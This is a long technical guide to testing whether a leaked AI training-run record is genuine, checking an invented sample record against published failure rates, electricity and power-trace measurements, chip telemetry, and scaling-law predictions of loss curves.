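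Logs also contain hardware details that differ from the sales literature. Nvidia advertises 288 GB of memory for the B300, while *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports 275,040 MiB for its machines. The two figures are nearly equal, because a MiB is slightly larger than a megabyte, but a forger working from a brochure might not know how the software prints the number.

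Most American clocks went forward an hour on 9 March 2025, during the sample run, so a log kept in local time there should also skip from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. Many data centres log in universal time, which has no skip. Passing all these checks is only weak evidence that the log is genuine, since anyone can look up release dates.

### Count the breakdowns

In most large runs, all the chips must finish each step together, so one broken part can stop the whole run. Even reliable parts cause frequent stops when there are enough of them. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on networking software for AI clusters, cites an estimate that a cluster with 100,000 network links, each lasting five years on average, would have its first failure within half an hour.

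The best-known measurement comes from Meta's run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions over 54 days on up to 16,384 chips. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or changes to the settings, and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Such figures are safer to take from the original paper, because they can change when others repeat them. Wan and colleagues write that Meta had a *hardware* failure every 2.78 hours, but that interval is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones and software bugs.

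Other runs have failed at broadly similar rates for their size:

- Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips.
- *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 103 recoveries in 21.9 days on 6,144 chips.
- *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of only 504. It also notes that failures became more frequent with size on two Meta research clusters, which Kokolis and colleagues studied in 2024.
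- BLOOM, an open model trained on 384 chips, lost one or two chips a week, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

Scaling each of these rates to the sample record's 16,384 chips and 80 days gives:

| Run | Chips | Reported failures | Expected in the sample record (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | about 620 |
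| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | about 380 |
| Beam | 6,144 | 103 in 21.9 days | about 1,000 |
| 504-chip cluster | 504 | 17 in 55 days | about 800 |
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 per week | about 490 to 980 |

The rows count slightly different things, since BLOOM's figure covers only broken chips and Meta's covers any unexpected stop. Rates also differ within one company. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, nearly three times the rate per server of their 32,000-chip job. A count of 250 or 1,500 interruptions would therefore be a reason to question a record but not to reject it.

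The sample record has no failures, so it does not pass this check. Better engineering cannot plausibly explain their absence. If failures occurred independently at one hundredth of Meta's rate, such a run would still average about six, and the chance of having none would be about 0.2%.

### Reasons a genuine log might show none

The most likely innocent explanation is that someone summarised the log. Software now handles most restarts automatically, and Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days. An employee who copied out the main facts might count only the stops that needed such intervention. At Meta's rate there would be about four of those in 80 days, so a run with none would still be a little lucky. A log can also lose its interruptions if someone joins up only the steps that counted towards the final model.

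A different training design could make the whole run stop less often. In the system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, a failure removes only the copy of the model that contains the broken chip, while the other copies keep training. The log would still show a drop in tokens per step, because the missing copy contributes no data until it returns. It would also show pauses, which they measured at about three minutes per recovery, compared with ten under the older method. The sample record gives the same 16 million tokens for every step, though that may be only the planned figure.

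Runs with spare machines are also interrupted. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 chips with four spare servers. When hardware failed, as it did almost every week, the team swapped in a spare and restarted the whole job from the latest checkpoint.

A raw log with timestamps would show which explanation is correct. Erben and colleagues also suggest that developers include an estimated hardware failure rate in the evidence they give regulators before a large run. If the developer had made such an estimate, a checker could compare the log with it as well as with Meta's figures.

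### What a raw log should contain

Suppose the source now sends a raw log with several hundred interruptions. Their number proves little, because a forger could copy Meta's published rate, so the next thing to examine is what happens around each one. Training stops, and after a gap it resumes from the last checkpoint, so the step number usually drops back and the software repeats some steps. In Beam's run, the median time from failure to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes. The first step after a restart is often slow. On Meta's largest cluster, it could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

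Engineers also stop runs on purpose. Wan and colleagues describe a job on about 1,000 chips that went through 28 runs in ten days, partly because of faults and partly because engineers kept changing the code. When engineers restarted it by hand, they sometimes went back several steps to confirm that the new code reproduced the old losses exactly, so stretches of the loss curve overlap. Training speed tended to jump after these restarts, and over two long jobs the changes raised MFU by factors of 1.25 and 1.58. A log in which the step number never goes back and the speed stays the same throughout would look quite unlike the log of this job.

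Failures should also cluster on a few machines. In the later Meta job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to only seven servers. A forger who assigns each failure to a random machine will miss this pattern. Some of the numerical errors were silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting a fault. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Copying Meta's published mix of causes is also risky for a forger, because the mix changes between jobs. Faulty GPUs were the leading cause for Llama 3, but faulty GPU computation ranked fourth in the later job, behind memory faults and two other causes.

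The speed of a genuine run also varies between failures. *MCCL* reports that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, long enough to affect over 600 consecutive steps at the sample record's pace. Meta saw its speed vary by 1 to 2% with the time of day, because the chips ran slower in the midday heat. The same variation in the sample record would change step times by about a tenth of a second over each day. Random noise added to invented step times would not produce this daily cycle, though a genuine run at a site with steadier cooling might not show one either.

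*Apertus* (2025) is a useful comparison because it includes charts of speed on 2,048 chips before and after its developers fixed their early problems. Speed varied widely at first, mainly because of slow storage and a fault in an Nvidia driver. After the fixes, it was steady, with regular dips when the software saved a checkpoint or cleared unused memory.

The same project shows why a checker should not expect every run to follow Meta's pattern. Coles and colleagues report more than 6 million GPU-hours over roughly three months, on up to 4,096 chips. The number of chips changed during the run, which explains why the total is below the nearly 9 million GPU-hours that 4,096 chips would use in three months. For the next version, the team shared its supercomputer with other users, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that for part of the time training continued only in night and weekend slots. A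 genuine log from that period therefore has long gaps that were not caused by failures.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents another open model family and gives the settings and speed for each stage of training, along with loss curves. The smaller of its two models processed 7,700 tokens per second per chip in ordinary pre-training and 4,000 when training on long texts. If a record includes a long-text stage, the recorded speed should fall during that stage too.

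Notes that engineers wrote during a run are some of the best evidence that it was real. Meta published its logbook from training an earlier model, OPT-175B, in which engineers recorded which machines had failed, who was restarting the job and what they had changed to stop the loss from diverging. Such notes contain guesses that later turn out to be wrong, which a forger would have to invent and then contradict. Loss spikes are a less dependable sign of authenticity, since Meta saw few of them when training Llama 3.1 405B and never had to intervene to correct one.

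Missing notes alone are not suspicious. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports that its own experiment records differ in which configurations and raw logs the team kept. A source may have only fragments, but a few hours of raw log on either side of a restart would be enough to test most of these patterns.

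## Check electricity against the chips and the site

The sample record lists 9 GWh of electricity for the whole run, an average of 286 watts per chip over its 31.5 million GPU-hours. That has to cover the chip, its share of the server and network, and cooling. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts for the chip alone.

### Add up the power from the chip outward

Eight H100s normally share a server with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. The manufacturer rates the whole server at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip, but servers draw less than this in use. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from one such server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The server drew a median of 7.92 kW, or 990 watts per chip, while training a model built on the 13-billion-parameter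 Llama 2. It reached 8.48 kW in a stress test that kept every chip and processor busy, and drew 1.86 kW, or about 232 watts per chip, when idle.

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines those measurements with benchmark results from clusters of up to 64 servers. Training a model the size of GPT-3 on 64 servers took an average of 7.67 kW per server, or 959 watts per chip, including a share of the network's electricity. No workload averaged more than 76% of the server's rated power. The sample record's cluster is 32 times the size of the 64-server cluster, and the researchers warn that bigger clusters may behave differently.

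Cooling and power conversion come last, and PUE covers both. Newkirk and colleagues use 1.1, which Google's parent company Alphabet reported for its sites in 2023, while *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) assumes 1.3. The full sum is

energy = GPU-hours × power per chip with its share of the server and network × PUE

| Sample record (invented), if the run happened | Low estimate | High estimate |
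|---|---|---|
| Server, per chip | 900 W, network included | 990 W |
| Allowance for network and storage, per chip | in the line above | 90 W |
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Total per chip | 990 W | 1,404 W |
| Energy for 31.5 million GPU-hours | 31 GWh | 44 GWh |

The sample record fails this check because its electricity total is less than a third of the lowest credible figure. Even idle, the servers would have used 7.3 GWh in that time, leaving 1.7 GWh for training and cooling.

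Smaller gaps are less suspicious, because people often estimate energy from ratings instead of reading a meter. Newkirk and colleagues tested two common shortcuts against measured energy. Multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's rating was off by 27% on average, and using the server's rating was off by 37%. Their own model was off by about 11%. The formula in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* multiplies the chip's rating by PUE and leaves out the rest of the server. For the sample record it gives 28.6 GWh, which is nearly credible because the high PUE partly offsets the omission. If a record works out to exactly 910 watts per H100, its energy figure probably came from this formula instead of a meter.

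Newer hardware needs its own power figures. Newkirk and colleagues describe racks rated at nearly 100 kW, and Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 chips each, are rated at about that much or more. That is roughly 1.4 kW or more per chip, before cooling. Measurements of H100 servers don't show how far below its rating a GB200 rack runs, so a checker should allow a wider margin for GB200 racks.

### Work back from the electricity to the compute

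The same figures give a third estimate of training compute, alongside those from the model and from the chips:

training compute = (energy ÷ total power per chip) × peak throughput × MFU

The division gives chip time, which has to be in seconds. At 990 watts per chip, 9 GWh would run H100s for 9.1 million GPU-hours. Performing 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP in that time would take 119% of the chip's BF16 peak. Changing the number of chips or the length of the run would not change this percentage, since neither appears in the formula. At the sample record's own MFU of 34%, 9 GWh corresponds to between 0.8 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the hypothetical cap, whereas the configuration implies nearly four times the cap.

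Energy follows computation closely enough to be worth checking between runs on the same hardware. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs, in which they trained existing models further on four or so chips at a time. Their fitted formula is

energy per token ≈ c₁ × active parameters + c₂ × sequence length + c₃ ÷ tokens per step

The three constants depend on the hardware and the model's design. The last term is a fixed overhead per step, which matters less as batches grow. The paper also reports that once a chip nears its power limit, extra work lengthens the run but barely raises the power. This is why GPU-hours predict the energy of a large run so well. If a source's records showed two runs on one cluster, the second using twice the tokens for the same electricity, one of the records would need an explanation.

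### Published figures are often estimates too

A checker will want to compare the result with a real run that reports both energy and GPU-hours. *Apertus* reports 5 GWh and about 6 million GPU-hours for its larger model's main run, but dividing them gives a meaningless 833 watts per chip, because the energy figure is based on a different number of GPU-hours. *Apertus* estimates the 5 GWh without metering it, by multiplying an assumed 560 watts per module, which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, by 8.8 million GPU-hours, the total for 4,096 modules running for 90 days. For 6 million GPU-hours, the same assumption gives 3.4 GWh.

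*Apertus 1.5* again uses 560 watts to calculate 1.1 GWh for about 2 million GPU-hours of further training. It also gives 5 GWh for the 9 million GPU-hours allocated over the whole project, so the 5 GWh figure appears in both reports but covers different things. Both teams chose the wattage before calculating the energy, so dividing energy by GPU-hours only checks their arithmetic.

Apertus is still useful as a rough comparison. Its larger model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, and the sample record's run would take 5.7 times as many. Scaling up the Swiss estimates by that factor gives 19 or 28 GWh, depending on the GPU-hour total used and excluding cooling. Even these low-powered modules would have needed at least twice the electricity listed in the sample record.

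Genuine estimates also contain mistakes. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, about an Arabic language model, puts the project's early experiments at 16,800 hours on A100 chips and 10.7 MWh. Each server had four chips rated at 400 watts and two processors rated at 280 watts, and the site's PUE was 1.35. Those figures give 12.2 MWh. Counting one processor per server instead of two would give the published number.

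### Reasons for a low figure

Some H100 runs do use very little power. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) reports energy and GPU-hours for a weather model on 4 to 32 H100s, which work out to an average of 263 to 281 watts per GPU, slightly less than in the sample record. Chips draw less power when they spend much of their time waiting. In tests by Latif and colleagues, an image classifier with small batches kept the chips busy only 36% of the time, and the server's median power draw fell to 4.68 kW. That explanation doesn't fit the sample record, in which each chip averages 339 trillion useful FLOP per second for 80 days.

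A partial meter reading would better explain the low figure. If the 9 GWh covered only a quarter of the cluster, such as one hall out of four, the average would be 1,144 watts per chip, well within the credible range. A reading for 20 of the 80 days would give the same result. The source should say which meter produced the figure, what was connected to it and when the readings began and ended. A forger could give the same explanation, but would then have to supply readings for the other three halls.

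### Match the power trace to the log

A power trace, a series of readings over time, is harder to invent than a figure for total electricity use. All the chips in a large run compute at about the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so the power rises and falls with each step. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts the computing phase at 55 to 80% of each cycle. In the benchmark data that Newkirk and colleagues studied, power followed a square wave when training language models but stayed nearly flat when training an image classifier.

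Estimates of the size of these swings vary. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to smooth them, says 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, a drop of 560 watts per chip. Newkirk and colleagues expect a drop of about 24 MW for 80,000 chips, or 300 watts each. These estimates imply a drop of between 5 and 9 MW for the sample record's cluster. The *EasyRider* figures can also be used to test the record's average of 4.7 MW, which would require its chips to compute for only about a quarter of each step, less than half the usual minimum.

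The timing of the swings can be compared more closely than their size. The sample record's steps average 6.9 seconds, so a genuine trace should show cycles of about that length, each matching a step in the raw log. Each step may also contain shorter ripples. Wang and colleagues took readings every tenth of a second and could distinguish the brief, high-power forward pass from the longer, more uneven backward pass. They warn that the sensors built into A100s and H100s measure only part of the time and can miss short spikes. On a large cluster, different groups of chips work on different layers at any moment, so some of the ripples will cancel out.

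The rhythm of the site's power draw should drift as the step times in the log do. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a site's meter to test whether an inspector could detect training without the operator's help. A standard test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm wandered slightly. Their own method, which follows the rhythm as it shifts, detected at least 96% when the operator wasn't hiding anything, with false alarms in 1% of cases. A checker with a raw log has an easier task, because the log gives the time of every step.

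The meter has to take readings often enough to show the power cycle of each training step. For steps of about a second, Kimpson and colleagues need at least two readings per second. The sample record's steps are slower, so one reading per second would be ample, but a utility meter that reports every 15 minutes would average over about 130 steps and show no cycle.

Interruptions last long enough to appear on slower meters. If a failure halted the sample record's cluster for ten minutes, its power draw would fall from at least 16 MW to about 4 MW, and the dip should coincide with a gap in the log. A forger who invents several hundred interruptions for the log must also add each one to the power trace. Checkpoints are less reliable markers. Wang and colleagues saw power drop to a plateau at every save, whereas *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data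 Centers* (2026) describes dips of a few milliseconds. Software that saves in the background may leave no visible dip.

A smooth trace can also be genuine. Sudden swings in demand can destabilise a power grid, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) studies how slower swings can set off oscillations. Operators have reason to install batteries or other equipment that evens out the load. With the design in *EasyRider*, the rack's draw could fall by 80% almost instantly while the draw from the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds. A checker needs to know whether the meter was on the chips' side of such equipment or the grid's side before drawing any conclusion from missing swings. Smoothing shifts electricity use by seconds or minutes, so it cannot explain a total that is too low by 22 GWh.

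### Classify telemetry from the chips

A source might also supply telemetry, the readings that chips report about their own power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to tell from nine such readings, taken once a second, whether a chip was training a model. It correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second stretches from 1,396 short runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. The runs included ordinary training, disguised training, chatbots answering questions, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. None used more than eight GPUs. Accuracy fell on some disguises that were not in the classifier's training data.

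The false-positive rate was 3.06%. If errors on different chips were independent, about 500 chips in a cluster of 16,384 doing no training would be flagged in any half-minute, so a few positive results from a large site don't show that it is training a model.

Rahman and Tajdari also assume that nobody can alter the readings, which they say would require protection built into the chips. Telemetry in a leaked record has no such protection. A forger could rent eight H100s for a day, train a small model, and copy the readings under thousands of invented chip names. The classifier would correctly label each copy as training. Duplicate readings would expose a forger who copied them unchanged, since real chips differ slightly and fail at different times.

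*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* instead looks for patterns over time in the power readings of a single GPU. It compares readings from training Llama and Qwen language models with readings from using the same models, and from training an older text model and an image classifier. This could help identify what kind of model a chip was training. A checker can't use either study to determine whether thousands of chips were working on the same model, which is what the sample record alleges.

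### Compare the run with what the site could supply

Electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run, whatever its operator reports. Using 31 to 44 GWh in 80 days means drawing 16 to 23 MW continuously. If the sample record's cluster were at a site with a 10 MW supply, the chip count would have to be wrong. The compute might still be possible, because about 9,400 H100s at an MFU of 60% could do the same training on 9.3 MW. At that MFU, about 2,400 H100s drawing 2.4 MW would reach the 10^25 FLOP cap in 80 days, so only a very small supply would rule out a violation.

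The capacity a company advertises is a poor guide to how much power its site uses. Newkirk and colleagues quote an electricity planner who could not tell how much power a "100 MW" facility would draw, and the advertised figure may include buildings that don't exist yet. The wiring can also usually supply more power than the servers use. The Brookhaven racks could supply 70 kW to five servers, which would together use about 40 kW at the measured median.

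*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* describes AI sites that run on their own generators and batteries with no grid power, so a site's grid connection does not always limit its electricity supply. For such a site, the checker would need records of generator output or fuel deliveries as well as the utility's records. A developer could also split a run between sites, in which case the limit is their combined supply.

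Metered consumption gives a tighter limit than capacity, but on a shared site it's only an upper limit on what the run used. If the utility's records showed 190 GWh for the 80 days, the sample record's run would fit easily, but so would many other uses of the electricity. A total of 20 GWh would rule out the run as described, even if it had used all of the site's electricity. If the sample record's 9 GWh came from a meter shared with other customers, the shortfall would be even larger, because some of that electricity would have gone to them.

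Hourly readings can reveal more than a total, even on a shared site. Moving the sample record's chips from idle to training would add about 12 MW around 6 January 2025, and the load would drop by about as much on 27 March if no other work was waiting. A utility's records might show both changes, or neither if the operator ran other jobs on the same chips before and after the training run.

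## Test the loss curve against known scaling behaviour

The loss curve shows how well the model learned during training. The sample record contains no loss figures, so an investigator would have to ask the source for the curve and the learning-rate schedule. Before seeing the curve, the investigator can estimate some of its features from the vocabulary size, the parameter count and the number of training tokens.

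### The first point

To compute the loss, the software takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, finds its natural logarithm, reverses the sign and averages over the batch. Perfect predictions would give a loss of 0. An untrained model has no reason to prefer one token to another, so it gives each a probability of roughly one divided by the vocabulary size, and

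initial loss ≈ ln(vocabulary size)

If the sample record's model used Meta's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss curve should start at about 11.76. A curve starting at 10.37 would instead fit a vocabulary of 32,000, and the source would have to explain the difference.

Some genuine curves don't start at the expected value. The random starting weights usually push the first value slightly higher. Loss falls quickly at first, so a log that averages the first hundred steps will show a lower value, and a run that continues from an existing model starts much lower. Some software reports loss in bits, which multiplies every value by 1.44. A correct first value is weak evidence that the record is genuine, because anyone who has trained a small model has seen this number and could reproduce it.

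### The last point

The best-known formula for the final loss comes from Google DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted

final loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text.

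Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper, in which the colour of each dot showed the loss. They found that the published formula fitted these points badly because DeepMind's paper had rounded the exponents and because the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values, as DeepMind's researchers later confirmed. The more precise exponents were still in comments in the source file of DeepMind's paper.

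| Coefficients | E | A | α | B | β | Predicted final loss, sample record (invented) | With half the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.82 | 1.84 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.81 | 1.83 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.89 | 1.90 |

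With DeepMind's printed coefficients, the sample record's loss of 1.82 consists of 1.69 for the ideal predictor, 0.046 for the model's limited size and 0.082 for the limited text. The last two terms are already small, so changing the model's size or the amount of text has little effect on the total. Halving the tokens raises the predicted loss by 0.018 with DeepMind's coefficients and by 0.009 with Epoch's. The two predictions for the same run differ by several times that amount, 0.07, so a checker can't detect a twofold lie about compute from the final loss.

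A checker can't tell from the final loss alone whether the run broke the cap. If the developer had trained the same model on 4.2 trillion tokens, which would take 10^25 FLOP, the predicted loss would be 1.86 or 1.91, depending on the formula. A final loss of 1.87 could therefore come from a permitted run or from one that used nearly four times the permitted compute.

The coefficients themselves are uncertain, so better arithmetic would not solve this. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, which is more than the effect of halving the data on the predicted loss. The sample record also lies outside the range of the original experiments, with 25 times as many parameters as the largest model and 32 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed slightly different trends for small and large models in their own data, and left that for later work.

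Other formulas may extrapolate better. *Skaling* (2026) compares the DeepMind form with a newer one on several sets of training runs, and the newer one mostly has smaller errors. On the most distant predictions, its error was about five sixths lower in one test but only 6% lower in another.

### The choice of model size

The same research can also be used to check, more loosely, whether a developer would have chosen this combination of parameters and tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase both at about the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Their faulty fit implied a ratio of about 70, but the corrected fit is consistent with 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and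 found that the recommendation to increase both at about the same rate still applied.

The sample record's ratio of 40 tokens per parameter is unremarkable. Its 400 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens lie between the recommended sizes from two methods in DeepMind's paper. One method gives 520 billion parameters and 13.4 trillion tokens for 4.19 × 10^25 FLOP. The other, which uses the faulty fit, gives 280 billion parameters and 20.1 trillion tokens for 3.52 × 10^25 FLOP.

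Many developers deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues at the chip maker Cerebras estimate that training at 234 tokens per parameter instead of 20 reaches the same loss with 62% fewer parameters but uses 67% more compute. A ratio far below 20 would be harder to explain in a recent record. Such ratios were normal before 2022, when developers trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens.

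### Tokenisers and training data

The predictions of 1.82 and 1.89 apply only to the mixture of text and the tokeniser that DeepMind used. A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, and a longer token is harder to guess. If one tokeniser averages 4 bytes of text per token and another averages 4.4, two models that predict the same text equally well would have losses of 1.82 and 2.00. That difference is ten times the effect on loss of halving the sample record's data.

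The type of text matters even more. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated some experiments on two other datasets with the same tokeniser and similar amounts of compute. Losses ranged from about 2.0 to 3.2 on web pages and from about 0.2 to 1.0 on computer code. Code is repetitive and has strict rules, so the next token is often easy to predict. A developer who put more code into the training data would get a lower loss without using more compute, so a checker could not call a final loss of 1.5 suspicious without knowing what the data contained.

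Changing the data mixture partway through the run can also make the loss jump up or down. Many developers now add mathematics, code or other selected material near the end of pre-training. The configuration should list the change at the same step as the jump.

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes the effect of the tokeniser. The conversion is

bits per byte = loss ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

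DeepMind published such figures for Chinchilla on the Pile, a public collection of texts. They range from 0.337 on code to 1.111 on mathematics exercises, with 0.667 on web pages. The run in the sample record would have used about 65 times Chinchilla's compute, so its model should do better on most of these texts. A reported value of 0.70 bits per byte on the web pages would therefore be a reason to doubt the record. A very low value would be weaker evidence against it, because the developer might have included the Pile in the training data.

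### How the learning rate shapes the curve

The formula predicts only the final loss of a run. A forger might still use it to draw a whole curve, by putting in the number of tokens processed at each step, but the resulting loss would be too low partway through the run. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to runs that had completed their learning-rate schedules, and they explain that a model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one that has finished a schedule half as long.

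The difference comes from the learning rate, which developers usually raise during a short warm-up and later lower. While it is high, the parameters move quickly towards better values but keep overshooting them. Lowering it lets them settle, so the loss falls further.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, give a formula for the loss at every step after the warm-up:

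loss at step t = L₀ + A × S^(−α) − R

Here S is the sum of all the learning rates used so far, including the warm-up, and R is the extra fall in loss from lowering the learning rate. L₀ is the part of the loss that more training would not remove. A and α, and B and β below, have different values from those in DeepMind's formula.

The reasoning starts from a run that never lowers its learning rate. If the steps are small, two runs whose learning rates add up to the same total have moved about the same distance and should have similar losses. The first two terms describe that constant-rate run. The researchers then added one reduction in the rate at a time and measured how much each changed the loss. R is the sum of these effects, and each reduction contributes

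B × size of the reduction × (1 − (C × x + 1)^(−β))

where x is the sum of the learning rates since the reduction, divided by the new rate raised to a power γ. The bracket starts near 0 and rises towards 1, so the benefit of a reduction arrives gradually. In one experiment, the researchers cut the rate to 30% of its previous value after 8,000 steps. The loss did not drop at once, but over the following steps it fell to about 0.09 below that of the constant-rate run.

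To test the formula, researchers fitted its seven coefficients to three runs of each model, the longest lasting 24,000 steps. They then predicted the loss in other runs with different schedules, some lasting 72,000 steps. The average error was 0.004 to 0.005 for models with 25 million, 100 million and 400 million parameters. Repeating one run with different random seeds, which set its random choices, changed the loss by about 0.001. The formula also predicted longer runs of a model with 1 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell somewhat at high peak learning rates and over long runs, and the coefficients changed with the batch size.

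A checker can't apply those coefficients to the sample record, because the formula does not include model size and each model therefore needs its own fit. No developer is likely to train a 400-billion-parameter model three times to test schedules, but a checker can fit the formula to the leaked curve itself, as Luo and colleagues did with the published curve of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The seven adjustable coefficients can hide many errors, but they can't produce a sharp fall in loss at a step where the recorded learning rate stays constant, or remove the fall in loss that should follow a large reduction in the rate.

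Comparing the loss curve with the listed learning-rate schedule catches a forger who drew the curve from DeepMind's formula. With the printed coefficients, that curve would fall by only 0.018 over the second half of the run, and its shape would be the same for any schedule. In a genuine run that lowered its learning rate mainly in the second half, the loss should fall by more.

### Compare runs of different sizes

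Developers rarely train a very large model without first training smaller ones, and the curves of the whole family can be compared. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that curves from models of different sizes can lie almost exactly on top of one another after a simple rescaling. They replaced the step number with x, the fraction of training completed, and the loss with

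normalised loss at x = (loss at x − L₀) ÷ (final loss − L₀)

Suppose a family of models has an L₀ of 1.69 and its largest model ends at a loss of 1.82. If that model's loss was 2.08 at some point in its run, its normalised loss at that point was (2.08 − 1.69) ÷ (1.82 − 1.69), or 3. A smaller model that ended at 2.19 should also have had a normalised loss of 3 at the same fraction of its own run, which means a loss of 1.69 + 3 × (2.19 − 1.69), or 3.19.

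The pattern follows from the kind of formula that DeepMind fitted. Give each model the amount of data that makes best use of its compute, and the penalty for limited text at the end of training is always the same multiple, r, of the penalty for limited size. At a constant learning rate, the normalised loss is then

(r × x^(−μ) + 1) ÷ (r + 1)

where μ is the exponent for data. Model size has dropped out, so every model in the family follows the same curve. Lowering the learning rate changes the curve's shape, but by nearly the same proportion for each model.

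Qiu and colleagues used a quantity they call the collapse deviation to measure how closely the curves agreed. At each value of x, it is the standard deviation of the normalised losses across all model sizes and random seeds, divided by their mean. They compared it with the noise floor, which is the relative variation in the loss above L₀ when the same model is retrained with different seeds.

With a constant learning rate, the collapse deviation was about equal to the noise floor. When the rate fell to zero, the deviation dropped below the noise floor for as much as the last half of training. This happens because dividing by a run's own final loss cancels most of the random variation the run has accumulated so far. Only the variation between that point and the end remains, and small steps add little of it. Models of different sizes can therefore agree more closely after rescaling than repeated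 runs of one model do before it. A forger who drew each curve separately and added realistic noise would not reproduce this agreement.

The test is sensitive to choices that barely affect the final loss. In one experiment, the researchers made the amount of data grow too quickly with model size, and the curves clearly separated even though the results were only slightly worse. But all of these experiments were small. The language-model-style networks had about 10 to 80 million parameters and learned to predict chess moves or the contents of tiny images. The sample record's model has 5,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these.

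### Why genuine families may not match

Bergsma and colleagues tried the method on language models closer to those that developers release. Their main family, Celerity, has models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that the curves matched when three things were the same for every model:

- the number of tokens per parameter
- the shape of the learning-rate schedule
- the optimiser's timescale, roughly the fraction of the run over which it averages its updates

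The last of these equals the batch size divided by the product of the learning rate, the weight decay and the total number of tokens. Weight decay is a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. A full configuration should include all four numbers. The Cerebras team also simplified the normalisation by dividing each loss by the final loss without subtracting L₀. This helps a checker because a small error in L₀ can greatly change the normalised loss of a large model. In the example above, raising L₀ by 0.03 would change it from 3 to 3.6.

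The same paper shows that the loss curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not collapse. Meta trained the models with different numbers of tokens per parameter and different optimiser timescales, so there was no reason to expect collapse. A failure to collapse therefore does not prove forgery. Even the Celerity curves separated slightly in places. At 20 tokens per parameter, they differed early on, probably because warm-up took up a different share of each run. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' curves drifted away near the end, when the loss improved more on the training text than on unseen text.

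A mismatch can be evidence of a real event. The loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model began to rise visibly after 90% of its training run. Comparing its curve with that of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had started at about 60%, when the team restarted the job on a different allocation of hardware. The code that calculated the loss had a numerical fault that appeared only when the software split batches into pieces of certain sizes. If a leaked curve drifts away from those of smaller models in the same family just after a restart in the run log, the agreement between the curve and the log supports the record's authenticity.

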